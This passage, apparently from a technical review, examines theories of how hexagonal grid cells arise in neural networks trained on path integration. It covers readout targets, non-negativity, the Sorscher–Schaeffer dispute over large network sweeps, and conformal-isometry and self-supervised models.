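These numbers are for an infinite floor densely covered with target cells. The simulations had 512 randomly placed cells and four walls, and normalisation distorts the bumps near a wall because those bumps have fewer neighbours. Sorscher and colleagues also trained their networks with a cross-entropy loss rather than the squared error used in the theory, but they report that numerical simulations with either loss gave similar results.

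### Why non-negative activity favours hexagons

The constraint that activity cannot fall below zero breaks the tie among mixtures of waves on the ring. A sum of waves goes negative in places, so it needs a constant offset to raise its lowest point to zero. The offset uses up part of the unit's fixed activity without helping to reconstruct the target, which has no power at zero frequency. The best pattern therefore has shallow troughs, which need only a small offset.

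| Pattern | Waves of height 1 | Highest value | Lowest value | Share of squared activity left in the waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | one | 1 | −1 | 33% |
| Square lattice | two, at right angles | 2 | −2 | 20% |
| Hexagonal lattice | three, at 60 degrees | 3 | −1.5 | 40% |

The hexagonal lattice is made of three waves at 60 degrees to each other. They all peak together at the lattice points but can never all reach their lowest values at the same place, so the lattice needs an offset of only 1.5. The mean squared activity is 2.25 for the offset and 1.5 for the waves, so the waves account for 1.5/3.75, or 40%, of the total.

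Adding weaker waves at other frequencies can fill in the troughs with less power, which narrows the gap. Dordek and colleagues proved that stripes and square lattices can never have more than 50% of their power in the useful waves, and they found a hexagonal solution with 51.2%, a small advantage. They applied the limit to weights, but the calculation is the same. They searched numerically because finding the best non-negative solution exactly is computationally intractable in general. Their simulations consistently produced hexagons, which is better evidence than the size of the margin.

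Sorscher and colleagues explain the same preference in a different way. They replace the strict limit with a smooth penalty on negative activity and expand it in powers of $g$. The constant, linear and squared terms do not distinguish between patterns on the ring. The cubic term depends on the average of $g^3$ over the floor, and for waves this average is zero unless three wavevectors add up to zero:

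$$k_1 + k_2 + k_3 = 0.$$

Three arrows of equal length add up to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle, and the corresponding waves make a hexagonal lattice. For maps with a mean square of 1, the average cube is $\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$ for a hexagonal lattice of peaks. It is zero for stripes and square lattices because their peaks and troughs mirror each other.

Non-negativity can produce a cubic term, and so can any response function that treats positive and negative activity differently. One example is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for any negative input. The tanh function does not produce a cubic term, because flipping the sign of its input only flips the sign of its output. Sorscher and colleagues chose non-negativity because firing rates cannot be negative, which is a much better biological reason than anyone has for the exact shape of the readout target.

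### How the room affects the lattice

Sorscher and colleagues approximate the arena as a room that wraps around at its edges, though real arenas do not. A whole number of periods must then fit along each wall, so the only possible wavevectors are points on a square lattice, $k = (2\pi/L)(m, n)$, where $L$ is the length of a wall and $m$ and $n$ are integers.

A broad Gaussian target is strongest at the longest wavelengths that fit in the room. For a width of 20 cm in a 2.2 m room, a wave with one period along either wall has 72% as much power as the zero-frequency component, compared with 52% for one period along both walls and 27% for two periods along one wall. Because the room makes the strongest non-constant waves run parallel to its walls, adding two of them at right angles gives a square lattice.

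Sorscher and colleagues compare these patterns with Cueva and Wei's square lattices. The comparison is suggestive, but the theory does not strictly apply to a network that outputs x and y coordinates. In such a network, the similarity of two positions is the product of their coordinates, which depends on where they are in the room as well as on the displacement between them.

The difference of softmaxes gives a larger ring, which passes close to many more of the available waves. With widths of 12 and 24 cm, the ring's radius is about 2.8 periods across the room. The wave with two periods along each wall, $(2,2)$, has almost exactly the maximum power, while $(3,0)$ has 98% of it and $(3,1)$ has 95%. Counting all directions, 16 lattice points have power within about 5% of the maximum. Without a limit on negative activity, units can mix these waves almost freely, so their maps should be irregular.

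No three points on a square lattice form an exact equilateral triangle, but some come close. The wavevectors $(3,1)$, $(-2,2)$ and $(-1,-3)$ sum to zero, and the angles between them are 117, 117 and 127 degrees. Their average power is about 3% below the maximum. On a perfect ring, even a very weak penalty on negative activity would select hexagons, but on the lattice the penalty must be strong enough to offset this 3% loss.

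The room can also create a false match with the brain. Dordek and colleagues trained 50 output units in sequence, each on what the earlier ones had left unexplained. They found two groups of hexagonal maps whose spacings differed by a factor of about 1.4, close to the 1.42 that experimenters had measured between neighbouring grid modules. But in a square room that wraps around, the shortest available wavevectors have lengths in the ratio 1, $\sqrt2$, 2, $\sqrt5$ and $\sqrt8$, so the second and third are each about 1.41 times as long as the one before. Sorscher and colleagues found similar clusters in their simulations and doubted that they explain the brain's modules, because the square room was an arbitrary choice.

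### Three architectures, one of them without velocity

To test how general the theory is, Sorscher and colleagues trained three kinds of network:

- a one-layer network like that of Dordek and colleagues, which receives place-cell activity and no velocity;
- an LSTM followed by a linear layer, like the network of Banino and colleagues;
- the simple recurrent network described earlier.

In the published maps, all three networks produced square lattices with Gaussian targets, and irregular patterns with some periodic structure when the targets had an inhibitory surround. Adding a limit on negative values turned the irregular patterns into regular hexagons.

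In the 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues measured the effect of non-negative activity separately in the simple recurrent network. They compared ReLU and tanh units at many strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large recurrent weights. The average grid score was higher with ReLU at every strength, but both kinds of network could path integrate accurately as long as the penalty was not too strong. Non-negative activity therefore changed the maps but was not necessary for path integration.

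The comparison between target shapes is harder to interpret because the training settings also differed. For the LSTM, the 2023 methods list a Gaussian width of 5 cm for the experiment that gave square lattices, which used the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,500 training batches. The centre-surround experiment used RMSProp, a learning rate of 0.0001 and 10,000 batches. A 5 cm Gaussian is also narrow for a 2.2 m room. Its power at three periods per wall length is still 83% of its power at zero frequency, so the target only weakly favours the longest waves. The training settings may therefore have contributed to the squares.

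The demonstration also leaves out one combination, Gaussian targets with non-negative activity. Dordek and colleagues had already tried something close to it in the one-layer network, using Gaussian inputs and non-negative weights, and found no hexagons. The two studies suggest that neither centre-surround targets nor non-negativity is enough without the other in this kind of network.

The one-layer network is the most informative of the three about where the hexagons come from. It has no velocity input, no memory and no position to update, yet it produces the same patterns as the path integrators, so path integration is not necessary for hexagonal maps in these models. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2023 paper, citing the model of Dordek and colleagues as a counterexample to the idea that grid cells imply path integration.

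There is also a close mathematical connection with older, hand-built models of grid cells. In those models, neurons on a sheet excite their near neighbours and inhibit more distant ones, which produces a hexagonal pattern of activity across the sheet. Improving the map $g$ by small steps follows the equation

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -\lambda g + \Sigma g,$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the total activity fixed. Locations with similar targets reinforce each other's activity, and locations with opposite targets suppress it. Sorscher and colleagues show that, with rectification and a constant input, this process has the same stable patterns as a hand-built network whose connections are given by $\Sigma$. The pattern forms across the floor in one case and across a sheet of neurons in the other. A researcher who chooses a centre-surround readout target therefore supplies, through the target, much the same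 structure that earlier modellers put into the connections by hand.

### What the theory leaves out

The theory treats each hidden map as freely adjustable, but training a real network adjusts the weights, which changes the maps only indirectly. The equations also omit the learning rate, the optimiser and dropout, all of which affected whether square lattices appeared in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments with Gaussian targets. The theory identifies the best maps but does not guarantee that gradient descent will find them. Schaeffer and colleagues call it a theory of static function-fitting, and they later tested it on thousands of trained networks.

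The theory also leaves out recurrence. A path integrator has to hold its activity steady when the animal stops and shift it by the right amount when the animal moves. The 2019 paper states that the theory does not explain how a network learns to do either. In 2023, Sorscher and colleagues examined a trained network and found many activity patterns that stayed stable without velocity input and formed a torus, as in recordings of grid cells. The outgoing connections of single units had little visible structure, but when they arranged the units by the position of their lattices and averaged over all of them, the connections were excitatory nearby and inhibitory further away. This is evidence that the trained network works somewhat like the hand-built models, but it comes from examining the network and does not follow from the theory.

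The targets may also be unrealistic. Dorrell and Whittington point out that experimenters have not observed place cells with this kind of inhibitory surround, and that plain Gaussians fit real place cells better. Dordek and colleagues suggest that inhibitory neurons in the hippocampus might produce such a surround. Sorscher and colleagues interpret the surround in the recurrent networks as grid cells exciting the place cells for the current position and inhibiting their neighbours. Either could be true, but the theory needs a surround of roughly the right strength, and nobody has shown that the brain has one. The theory also assumes that all the target cells have the same shape. When Dordek and colleagues mixed place cells of two widths, they did not get two grid modules. The wider cells set the spacing, probably because they have far more power. At equal height, doubling the width of a bump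 multiplies its peak power by 16.

Finally, the theory does not explain why all the grid cells in a module share one orientation. The triangle of wavevectors can sit at any angle on the ring, so the lattices of separate units can be rotated relative to one another. Dorrell and Whittington argue that adding path integration aligns them.

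## Eleven thousand path-integrating networks and the dispute that followed

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks to find out how often path integration leads to grid cells. Most tracked position accurately, but few had any units resembling grid cells. Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022 that their theory had predicted this pattern, and Schaeffer and colleagues responded in December 2023. The two groups disagree partly about results that one obtained and the other did not, and partly about what it means to claim that grid cells emerge from path integration.

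### What the sweep varied

Every network had the same path-integration task in the usual 2.2 m arena. Schaeffer and colleagues varied:

- the architecture (a plain recurrent network, an LSTM or one of two simpler gated networks);
- the response function of the units (sigmoid, tanh, ReLU or linear);
- the optimiser, dropout, weight decay and random starting weights;
- the readout target (x and y coordinates, polar coordinates, Gaussian bumps, DoG or DoS);
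- for the bump-like targets, the width of the bumps, the relative width of the surround and the number of bumps per simulated place cell.

Training every combination of settings would have taken too much computing, so the researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grid cells. They argue that this choice favoured the earlier studies.

Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as a path integrator if its position error was below 10 cm, a cutoff they chose because the decoding step is itself noisy. They counted it as possibly having grid cells if at least one hidden unit had a grid score above 0.8. Earlier studies had used thresholds between 0.3 and 0.37, but many artificial units with scores above 0.4, and some with scores as high as 1.3, looked nothing like grid cells. The researchers disagreed among themselves about the threshold and settled on 0.8 as a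 compromise. From example maps, they judged that a unit had a decent chance of being a grid cell only if its score was above about 1.15.

Under the one-unit rule, many networks could pass by chance. Most had 1,024 hidden units, so if one noise map in 10,000 scored above 0.8 and the maps were independent, about 10% of these networks would pass without containing a lattice. In an online summary, Schaeffer and colleagues reported that fewer than 10% of accurate path integrators had possible grid-like units. A network that fails such a lenient test almost certainly has no grid cells, but passing it doesn't show that a network has any.

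### Results by target

| Readout target | Position tracking | Grid-like units |
|---|---|---|
| x and y, or polar coordinates | mostly accurate | none |
| Gaussian bumps | mostly accurate | none, though some triangular maps scored highly |
| DoG, equal heights | accurate in the networks shown | none |
| DoG, adjusted heights | accurate | one run in 1,086 matched the DoS networks |
| DoS | mostly accurate | in some networks, depending on the width |
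| DoS, several bumps per cell and mixed widths | accurate | none |

Bump-like targets differ from coordinates in two ways. They have a different shape, and there are hundreds of them instead of two. To separate the two differences, Schaeffer and colleagues also used a target with 512 outputs, each a random weighted sum of x and y plus a constant. This did not produce grid cells either, and the theory explains why. If the weights $a_i$ and constants $b_i$ are uniform between −1 and 1, the similarity of two positions is

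$$\Sigma(x,x') = \sum_{i=1}^{512} (a_i\cdot x + b_i)(a_i\cdot x' + b_i) \approx \tfrac{512}{3}\,(x\cdot x' + 1).$$

This contains only three patterns: a flat map and a slope along each of the two axes. Adding more outputs of the same kind changes only the factor in front, so the hexagons cannot come from the large number of outputs.

Three papers by Sorscher and collaborators described a DoG target whose two bumps had equal heights, but their published code used the DoS. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained ReLU networks on the target as described, no grids appeared at any of the widths they tried, which agrees with the theory. A reader who rebuilt the networks from the text alone would therefore have failed to reproduce the main result.

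Schaeffer and colleagues then kept the widths at their best values and varied the heights of the two bumps. The theory predicts lattices only within a certain range of height ratios, and none appeared outside it. Within the range, most networks should have learned lattices, but most had grid scores no better than those of smoothed noise with its negative values set to zero. A denser search inside the range, with heights close to those of the DoS, took 1,086 runs. One run, whose narrow bump was 3.57 times as high as its wide one, did at least as well as the DoS networks. Two other runs with the same settings but different random seeds had poor grid scores.

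The spectrum of the target cannot explain that difference, because all three runs had the same target. It also does not explain why the DoS worked so much better, because at a height ratio of 3.57 the strongest wavelength is about 75 cm, compared with 78 cm for the DoS, and there is little power at zero frequency. The theory therefore gives a condition that seems necessary for hexagons in these networks but is far from sufficient.

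### One module, with a spacing chosen in advance

Schaeffer and colleagues used DoS targets of many widths to study the spacing of the lattices. In almost every network, the spacings formed a single cluster, and they grew steadily with the width of the target. A researcher who chooses the width therefore also sets the grid spacing, and cannot present that spacing as a prediction about the brain.

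No single network reproduced the brain's series of modules. Schaeffer and colleagues pooled the spacings from networks with different target widths as a stand-in for modules, but the ratios between neighbouring clusters were closer to 1 than the brain's ratio of about 1.4 is. Both sides agree that the modules are missing, since Schaeffer and colleagues note that the 2019 paper by Sorscher and colleagues had already acknowledged it.

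The last row of the table comes from an attempt to make the targets more like real place cells. Schaeffer and colleagues took the best settings for producing grids and gave each simulated place cell one bump plus a random number of extra bumps, four on average, with widths between 6 cm and 1 m. The networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the grid cells disappeared.

This test both added DoS bumps and mixed their widths. In theory, extra bumps at random locations multiply the expected power of every wave by the same factor, so they should not change which wave is strongest, but mixing widths does change it. For widths spread evenly between 6 cm and 1 m, and a surround twice as wide as the centre, the combined spectrum peaks at a wavelength of about 4.4 m, twice the side of the arena.

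The test's place cells were also more extreme than real ones would ordinarily be in a room of this size. A bump with a standard deviation of 1 m covers most of the floor, and Jeffery describes place cells in a small laboratory box as usually having one or two firing spots. A milder mixture would better show whether realistic variety removes the grids.

### Why x and y produced no grids

The sweep did not repeat the experiment in which Cueva and Wei found grid-like units in networks that output x and y, so the empty first row of the table is not a failed replication. Cueva and Wei found these units only when they both added noise to every unit and penalised squared activity. None of the Cartesian settings listed by Schaeffer and colleagues adds such noise or penalises activity directly, though half of them use dropout in the recurrent layer, which is a kind of noise.

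The sweep also differed from Cueva and Wei's study in other ways, any of which could affect the maps. Cueva and Wei trained networks of 100 units on walks of 500 time steps, with an optimiser that uses the curvature of the error. The sweep used 1,024 units, walks of 20 steps and more common optimisers.

The grid score also affects which networks count as successful. Square lattices cannot score above zero, even with the sweep's averaging rule, so the 0.8 threshold would have rejected the clearest units that Cueva and Wei found in a square arena. Schaeffer and colleagues also looked for square lattices and report that lattices of any shape appeared only with DoS targets, but their count of successful networks relies on the hexagonal score.

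The two studies are therefore compatible. Together they suggest that learning to output coordinates does not produce a lattice by itself, but may do so when noise and an activity penalty are added.

### What the sweep can establish about rarity

Schaeffer and colleagues framed their experiment as estimating the approximate probability that a network trained to path integrate will have grid cells. That probability depends on how often the researcher tries each setting, as well as on how the networks behave. Suppose 20% of DoS networks develop grid cells and no others do. The overall rate is then 9% if 45% of the networks have DoS targets, 4% if the researcher divides the runs equally among the five kinds of target, and 20% if every network has a DoS target.

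The 45% is realistic, because the settings that Schaeffer and colleagues listed in the August 2022 preprint give about 17,000 combinations, of which about 45% use DoS targets. The preprint reports somewhat more than 5,500 trained networks, so they evidently trained only some of the combinations. The total rose to more than 11,000 in the final paper, partly because they added the runs with adjusted heights. Each of these decisions changes the percentage, and there is no natural way to decide how many runs each target should have. The preprint's description of the successful targets as "vanishingly small" in the space of possible functions has the same problem.

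Thousands of networks learned to path integrate accurately without hexagonal units, which shows that such networks do not need these units to do so. This conclusion does not depend on how the networks were sampled, because a handful would have been enough to support it. The large number of runs makes it unlikely that hexagonal units were missing because of one unlucky choice of architecture or optimiser.

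### The reply of November 2022

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher and colleagues argued that the new results confirmed their theory, writing that "hexagonal grid cells robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should". Their 2019 paper had already shown how the lattices depend on the target and on non-negative activity. The short summary at the front of their *Neuron* paper lists non-negative firing rates and centre-surround outputs as essential.

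The theory does account for most of the table. Coordinates favour slopes, Gaussian bumps and equal-height DoG targets have their greatest power at zero frequency, and the mixture of widths favours waves too long for the arena. It also accounts for many failures among the DoS networks. If the central bump has width $\sigma$ and the surround is $s$ times as wide, the predicted spacing between lattice points is

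$$d = \frac{4\pi}{\sqrt3}\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{s^2-1}{4\ln s}}.$$

For $s = 2$ this is the 7.55 widths calculated earlier, and for $s = 4$ it is 11.9 widths. The DoS settings in the preprint combine 16 widths with 5 values of $s$, making 80 pairs. For 11 of them, the predicted spacing is larger than the arena. For 52 of them, fewer than two spacings fit along a wall, so a lattice would be hard to recognise even if the network had learned one. Such runs shouldn't count as evidence that grid cells are fragile, because the theory doesn't predict a clear lattice for them.

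This defence explains the failures outside the favourable range better than those within it. It does not explain the 1,085 runs with adjusted heights that fell short, or the two seeds that failed at a setting where a third seed succeeded. The theory's correct predictions of failure also make it harder to apply to the brain. If mixed widths remove the lattice, and real place cells have mixed widths, the theory predicts that an animal should not develop grid cells by using place cells as its targets.

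### The answer of December 2023

In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction*, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the reply had misread their complaint as one about fine-tuning. They objected that earlier papers had chosen an improbable target because it produces hexagons, and then presented the hexagons as a result of path integration. They also reported new experiments on three factual questions.

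In the code that Sorscher and colleagues released, the square lattices had depended on dropout and other choices in training an LSTM network. Schaeffer and colleagues returned to the simpler recurrent network and trained it on Gaussian targets with widths from 5 to 50 cm, in steps of 2.5 cm. They looked for hexagonal lattices in networks with ReLU units and square lattices in networks with tanh units. In both cases, the networks scored lower than most kinds of smoothed noise, while DoS networks with a width of 12 cm scored higher than most kinds.

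This conflicts with the square maps that Sorscher and colleagues obtained from broad Gaussian targets in a simple recurrent network. Differences in training could explain the discrepancy, as they did for the LSTM, but the new experiments do not identify which ones. The conflict has limited bearing on claims about the brain, because the disputed lattices are square and grid cells have hexagonal firing patterns.

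Schaeffer and colleagues had varied the width of the DoS target from 8 to 20 cm and found that small changes could make the grids disappear. In their online summary, they wrote that 12 cm works well but 11 and 13 cm do not. The reply reported that grids were robust to the width, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it showed only widths from 11 to 13 cm. The only difference they could find in the published settings was the number of hidden units, which was 1,024 in their sweep and 4,096 in the reply. They repeated the sweep with 4,096 units and again found that the grids depended strongly on the width.

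The larger networks should have been more likely to contain at least one high-scoring unit. At the same false-positive rate of one in 10,000 units, about 34% of networks with 4,096 units would pass the one-unit rule by chance, compared with 10% of the smaller ones. Network size is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

Whether the failures count against the theory depends on where they occur. At 20 cm, the predicted spacing is about 151 cm and only one and a half periods fit along a wall, so a poor lattice would not be surprising. Between 11 and 13 cm, the theory predicts little change except an increase in spacing from about 83 to 98 cm. A sharp loss of grids at 11 cm would therefore be a failure of the theory, and the two sides' reports conflict in this range. Networks could keep their grids around 12 cm but lose them further from that value, which would fit the reply's results and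 the wider sweep but not the remark about 11 and 13 cm.

**Square lattices with non-negative units.** Schaeffer and colleagues compared tanh units with ReLU units under the standard DoS settings for producing grids. ReLU raised the hexagonal scores, as the theory predicts, but it raised the fourfold symmetry scores of the same networks even more. The maps with high fourfold scores did look square. Schaeffer and colleagues had trained the networks 20 times as long as Sorscher and colleagues had, so stopping too early cannot explain the squares.

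The square room may be part of the reason, because no three of the waves that fit between its walls form an exact equilateral triangle. If so, the mathematics would still hold for an unlimited floor, but the prediction that networks trained in a square room develop only hexagonal lattices would still be wrong. The networks would also match the brain less well, because real grid cells stay largely the same in familiar rooms of different sizes.

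The rejoinder also identifies an assumption that fails for whole populations. To extend their theory from one hidden unit to many, Sorscher and colleagues required the maps of different units to be orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two maps averages to zero over the floor. The trained networks badly violate this requirement, as do real grid modules, which contain many cells whose lattices almost coincide. The requirement also forces units to spread over more and more waves. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that, with 4,096 units and a broad enough spectrum, the best solution would probably contain hundreds of different spacings, whereas a rodent has perhaps four to eight modules.

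### Comparing the targets with real place cells

Recordings can test two assumptions the theory makes about the targets. The first is that the population represents all parts of the floor in the same way, so that the similarity between its responses at two locations depends only on the displacement between them. The second is that the targets have the right centre-surround structure. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) tested both against data from hippocampal place cells.

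For the first, they used 320 calcium-imaging sessions recorded by another laboratory. In each session they calculated the similarity of the population's activity at every pair of locations, the $\Sigma$ of the theory. If the first assumption holds along a line of evenly spaced locations, every diagonal of this table contains a single repeated value, as in the table on the left:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&1\\2&4&2\\1&2&4\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}4&2&1\\2&4&2\\1&2&7\end{pmatrix}$$

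In the table on the right, the third location has more activity, perhaps because it contains a reward. To measure the departure from uniformity, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced each diagonal with its average and calculated the distance between the new table and the original. Here the main diagonal becomes 5, 5, 5. The distance is $\sqrt{1+1+4} \approx 2.4$, about 25% of the size of the original table.

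They compared the recordings with samples from 15,000 artificial place cells of the kind used to train networks, matching each sample to a recording session in the numbers of cells and locations. The recordings differed from the artificial cells in absolute distance ($p \approx 5\times10^{-5}$) and percentage error ($p \approx 10^{-87}$). This was unsurprising, since earlier studies had found that place cells cluster around rewards, landmarks and borders.

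The tiny p-values show that the two sets of tables differ, but not that the difference is large enough to prevent grid cells from forming. The artificial cells all had the same ideal shape, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not describe adding recording noise to them, so a noisy but uniform population might also have failed the test. The leading eigenvectors of the recorded tables, which are the best hidden maps according to the theory, are more relevant, and they were not periodic in the four randomly chosen sessions shown. But if activity never goes negative, the first eigenvector cannot change sign, even in a uniform population, so only the later ones can reveal waves.

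The second assumption is harder to test because researchers disagree about what the readout corresponds to in the brain. If it is the firing of place cells, many years of recordings show no sign of the required surround. But a firing rate cannot fall below zero, so spikes would not reveal inhibition around the firing field if the cell is already silent there. Sorscher and colleagues later suggested that the readout might be the input that place cells receive below the threshold for firing. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore checked published recordings of the voltage inside place cells, where inhibition could appear as a dip on either side of the firing field, and found no such dips. They compared selected examples from three studies by eye, so they could have missed a weak surround, but the theory needs a fairly strong one.

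A third possibility is that the readout represents only the part of a place cell's input that comes from grid cells. Other inputs could then hide the surround in the cell's total voltage. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no dataset or technique that could test this. The proposal could be true and would reconcile the theory with the available evidence, but it adds no evidence for the theory until someone can measure that input.

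### What "emerges from path integration" means

The two sides agree that whether path integration produces hexagonal units depends on the readout target, and that a suitable centre-surround target together with non-negative activity can produce them. They disagree about how to describe this. In the abstract of a 2020 preprint, quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, Sorscher and colleagues wrote that hexagonal grids "arise generically" in biologically plausible networks trained to path integrate. The corresponding sentence in their *Neuron* paper drops "generically" and adds "under simple biologically plausible constraints". That paper's highlights mention path integration and non-negative firing but not the target.

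Schaeffer and colleagues are right that someone who read only the highlights would be misled, though Sorscher and colleagues are also right that the full papers showed how the target changed the maps. Hexagons appeared in the one-layer network without path integration, and thousands of networks path integrated without hexagons. In these models, "emerges from path integration" is therefore accurate only in the weak sense that the hexagons appear in networks that also path integrate.

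A referee's comment published with the review by Dorrell and Whittington helps to explain why the argument became so confused. Researchers who have independent grounds for a model's biological constraints can test whether a proposed function leads to grid cells, and if it does, the result supports that function. Researchers who are already sure of the function can instead ask which constraints are needed to produce grid cells. The referee notes that critics have faulted models like that of Sorscher and colleagues for being used to attempt both at once. A researcher who adjusts the target until hexagons appear learns something about the target, but cannot also use those hexagons as evidence that path integration is what grid cells are for.

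Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that finding grid cells in a network does not identify the brain's objective, because several different objectives can have the same best solution. And since one objective can have many good solutions, even the correct objective may not lead a network to the brain's solution. They add that probably nobody would have predicted grid cells from these networks if physiologists had not already found them. This is plausible, given how specific the target has to be, but explanations found after the fact can still be correct.

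### Sensitivity and realism

The dependence on exact settings is a weaker objection than the size of the sweep suggests. Evolution and development could have given the brain a narrow range of widths and connection strengths. The hand-built models that Fiete and others favour also produce hexagons only when excitation and inhibition have suitable ranges and strengths, so if sensitivity alone refuted a model, it would count against those as well. But when most settings produce no grid cells, a supporter of the model needs independent evidence that the brain has the settings that do.

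The more serious objection is that the readout target is unrealistic, since the evidence so far suggests that real place cells do not match it. They do not visibly have the required surround, they vary in width, and they favour some locations over others. These facts do not depend on how anyone sampled the settings, whereas the percentage of successful networks does.

Supporters of the theory can still defend it. The individual targets need not look like a DoS as long as the whole population has the right similarities between locations, and Dordek and colleagues obtained hexagons without any surround by using changes in place-cell activity. Either idea could lead to a more realistic model, but supporters would have to find a population in the brain with the right similarities and show that a recurrent network trained to reproduce its activity develops hexagonal units.

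## Grid cells without a hand-designed place-cell readout

Several groups have tried to produce hexagonal units without giving the simulated place cells an inhibitory surround. Some keep plain Gaussian place cells and add a rule about distances. Others drop the place-cell target and train the network to keep locations distinguishable, or to predict what the simulated animal will sense next.

### Matching distances in the code to distances on the floor

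Gao, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *On Path Integration of Grid Cells*, proposed that a step of a given length should change the grid code by the same amount in every direction. If $g(x)$ is the list of all the units' activities at location $x$, the condition for small steps is

$$\lVert g(x+\Delta x)-g(x)\rVert = s\,\lVert \Delta x\rVert ,$$

where $s$ is a scaling factor. Later papers call this conformal isometry. *On Conformal Isometry of Grid Cells* argues that animals need a distance-preserving code to plan paths. The condition therefore has a possible use that nobody had to infer from the shape of grid cells.

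In *Self-Supervised Grid Cells Without Path Integration*, Pettersen and others trained networks to preserve distances over short ranges. Dorrell and Whittington give the loss as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\Big[e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\big(\lVert x-x'\rVert-\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert\big)^2\Big],$$

together with non-negative activity, a fixed length for $g$ and a term for total activity. The exponential weight means that only pairs of locations within roughly $\sigma$ of each other count.

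Dorrell and Whittington show that this loss selects a band of spatial frequencies, much as the centre-surround target does. Two units whose activities along a line are $\cos kx$ and $\sin kx$ illustrate why. The distance between their codes for two points $d$ apart is $2\lvert\sin(kd/2)\rvert$. The table compares this distance with the true distance $d$, in arbitrary units.

| Wavelength | True distance 0.5 | True distance 1.0 | True distance 1.5 |
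|---|---|---|---|
| 25.1 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 6.3 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 1.36 |
| 1.3 | 1.90 | 1.20 | 1.14 |

The long wave barely changes over these distances, and the short one has begun to repeat, so the loss is lowest for a wavelength in between. Dorrell and Whittington find that the best frequency is inversely related to $\sigma$. Choosing $\sigma$ therefore sets the grid spacing, just as choosing the width of the bump did before.

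The requirement that all directions be equal also favours hexagons over squares. In a code of two waves at right angles, when the animal takes a step a quarter of a wavelength long, the neural distance is about 5% greater for a diagonal step than for a step along one of the waves. In a code of three waves at 60 degrees, it varies by only about 0.1% with direction. This calculation allows negative activity, so it is only part of the explanation. Dorrell and Whittington note that hexagons appear when total activity is measured as the sum of the activities but not as the sum of their squares, which they call a mathematical puzzle.

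Real grid maps preserve distances only roughly. The lattice bends along the walls of trapezoidal enclosures, and its spacing shrinks near boundaries. Dorrell and Whittington think these distortions could be compatible with an undistorted code if walls and other cues shift the code to a new position as the animal approaches them.

### Gaussian place cells with and without the distance rule

In the large sweep, networks trained on plain Gaussian place cells developed no grid cells. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the distance rule changes this. Its targets were Gaussian bumps 7 cm wide in a 1 m arena, and the weights from the grid units to the place cells could not be negative.

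They built the rule into the network's update instead of adding a loss. If $f$ is the rate at which the code changes for movement in direction $\theta$, the network replaces a step of length $\Delta r$ by

$$\overline{\Delta r} = \frac{s\,\Delta r}{\lVert f(g(x),\theta)\rVert}.$$

Suppose moving a centimetre north would change the code by 2 and moving a centimetre east would change it by 1. With $s = 1.5$, the network reduces the first change and increases the second so that both equal 1.5.

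With this normalisation, hexagonal maps appeared in a linear network and in nonlinear ones. The linear network's average grid score was 0.86, and 82.5% of its units scored above 0.37. The corresponding nonlinear figures were 0.87 and 87.6%. Without the normalisation, the example maps show stripes or other non-hexagonal patterns. Hexagons therefore do not require a surround, even when the network still has a place-cell target.

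The several grid sizes in these networks are less informative, because Xu and colleagues divided the units into groups before training and normalised each group separately. The groups' spacings cluster around 0.47, 0.77 and 1.01. Xu and colleagues report ratios of 1.37 and 1.31 between neighbouring clusters, close to the brain's, but the first two cluster means give a ratio of 1.64.

Their mathematical argument for hexagons is also weaker than the experiment. They argue that conformal isometry makes the lattice's two basic periods equal in length, which leaves only square and hexagonal lattices. This omits rhombic lattices, which also have equal periods but at other angles. They then argue that a hexagonal lattice fits more waves below a given frequency, and so reproduces the place cells better. It does fit more waves if the two lattices have the same lowest nonzero frequency, but if their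 points have the same spacing, the square lattice fits about 15% more.

An earlier paper from the group, *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022), left open whether hexagons come from the recurrent network or from its interaction with place cells. A network with no place cells tests this more directly.

### Training on pairs of locations

A year after their sweep, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, built a network with 128 recurrent units and no readout. At each step, a small auxiliary network converts the velocity into a full matrix of recurrent weights, which updates the units' activity. The update then sets negative activities to zero and scales the activity vector to length 1.

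In each training batch, 130 simulated animals start from the same point and take the same 60 steps in different orders. They all finish at the same place and often cross one another's paths on the way. Four losses compare the network's codes:

- Separation: for each pair of moments at which the animals are more than $\sigma_x$ apart, add $\exp(-\lVert g-g'\rVert^2/2\sigma_g^2)$. This is 1 if the codes are identical and close to 0 if they are very different.
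- Path invariance: for each pair less than $\sigma_x$ apart, add $\lVert g-g'\rVert^2$, so that different routes to a location lead to the same code.
- Capacity: subtract $\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$, where $\bar g$ is the average code over the batch.
- Conformal isometry: add the variance of $\lVert g_t-g_{t-1}\rVert/\lVert v_t\rVert$ over steps shorter than $\sigma_x$.

The researchers set $\sigma_x$ to 5 cm and $\sigma_g$ to 0.4. The capacity loss is the least intuitive of the four losses because it pulls all the codes towards one another. It is −1 for two identical codes and −0.5 for two codes at right angles. It works against the separation loss, so the network has to give visited locations distinct codes while using as little of the space of possible codes as it can, which leaves room for locations it has not visited.

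The trained network in the main example had three modules with different spacings. Several modules also appeared when Schaeffer and colleagues varied the main settings by about half an order of magnitude. During training the simulated animals stayed within 1.2 m of their starting point, but the grids extended with the same spacing across boxes 2, 3 and 4 m wide. Banino and colleagues' network, by contrast, usually froze outside its training arena.

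The ablations suggest that different losses are responsible for different features of the code:

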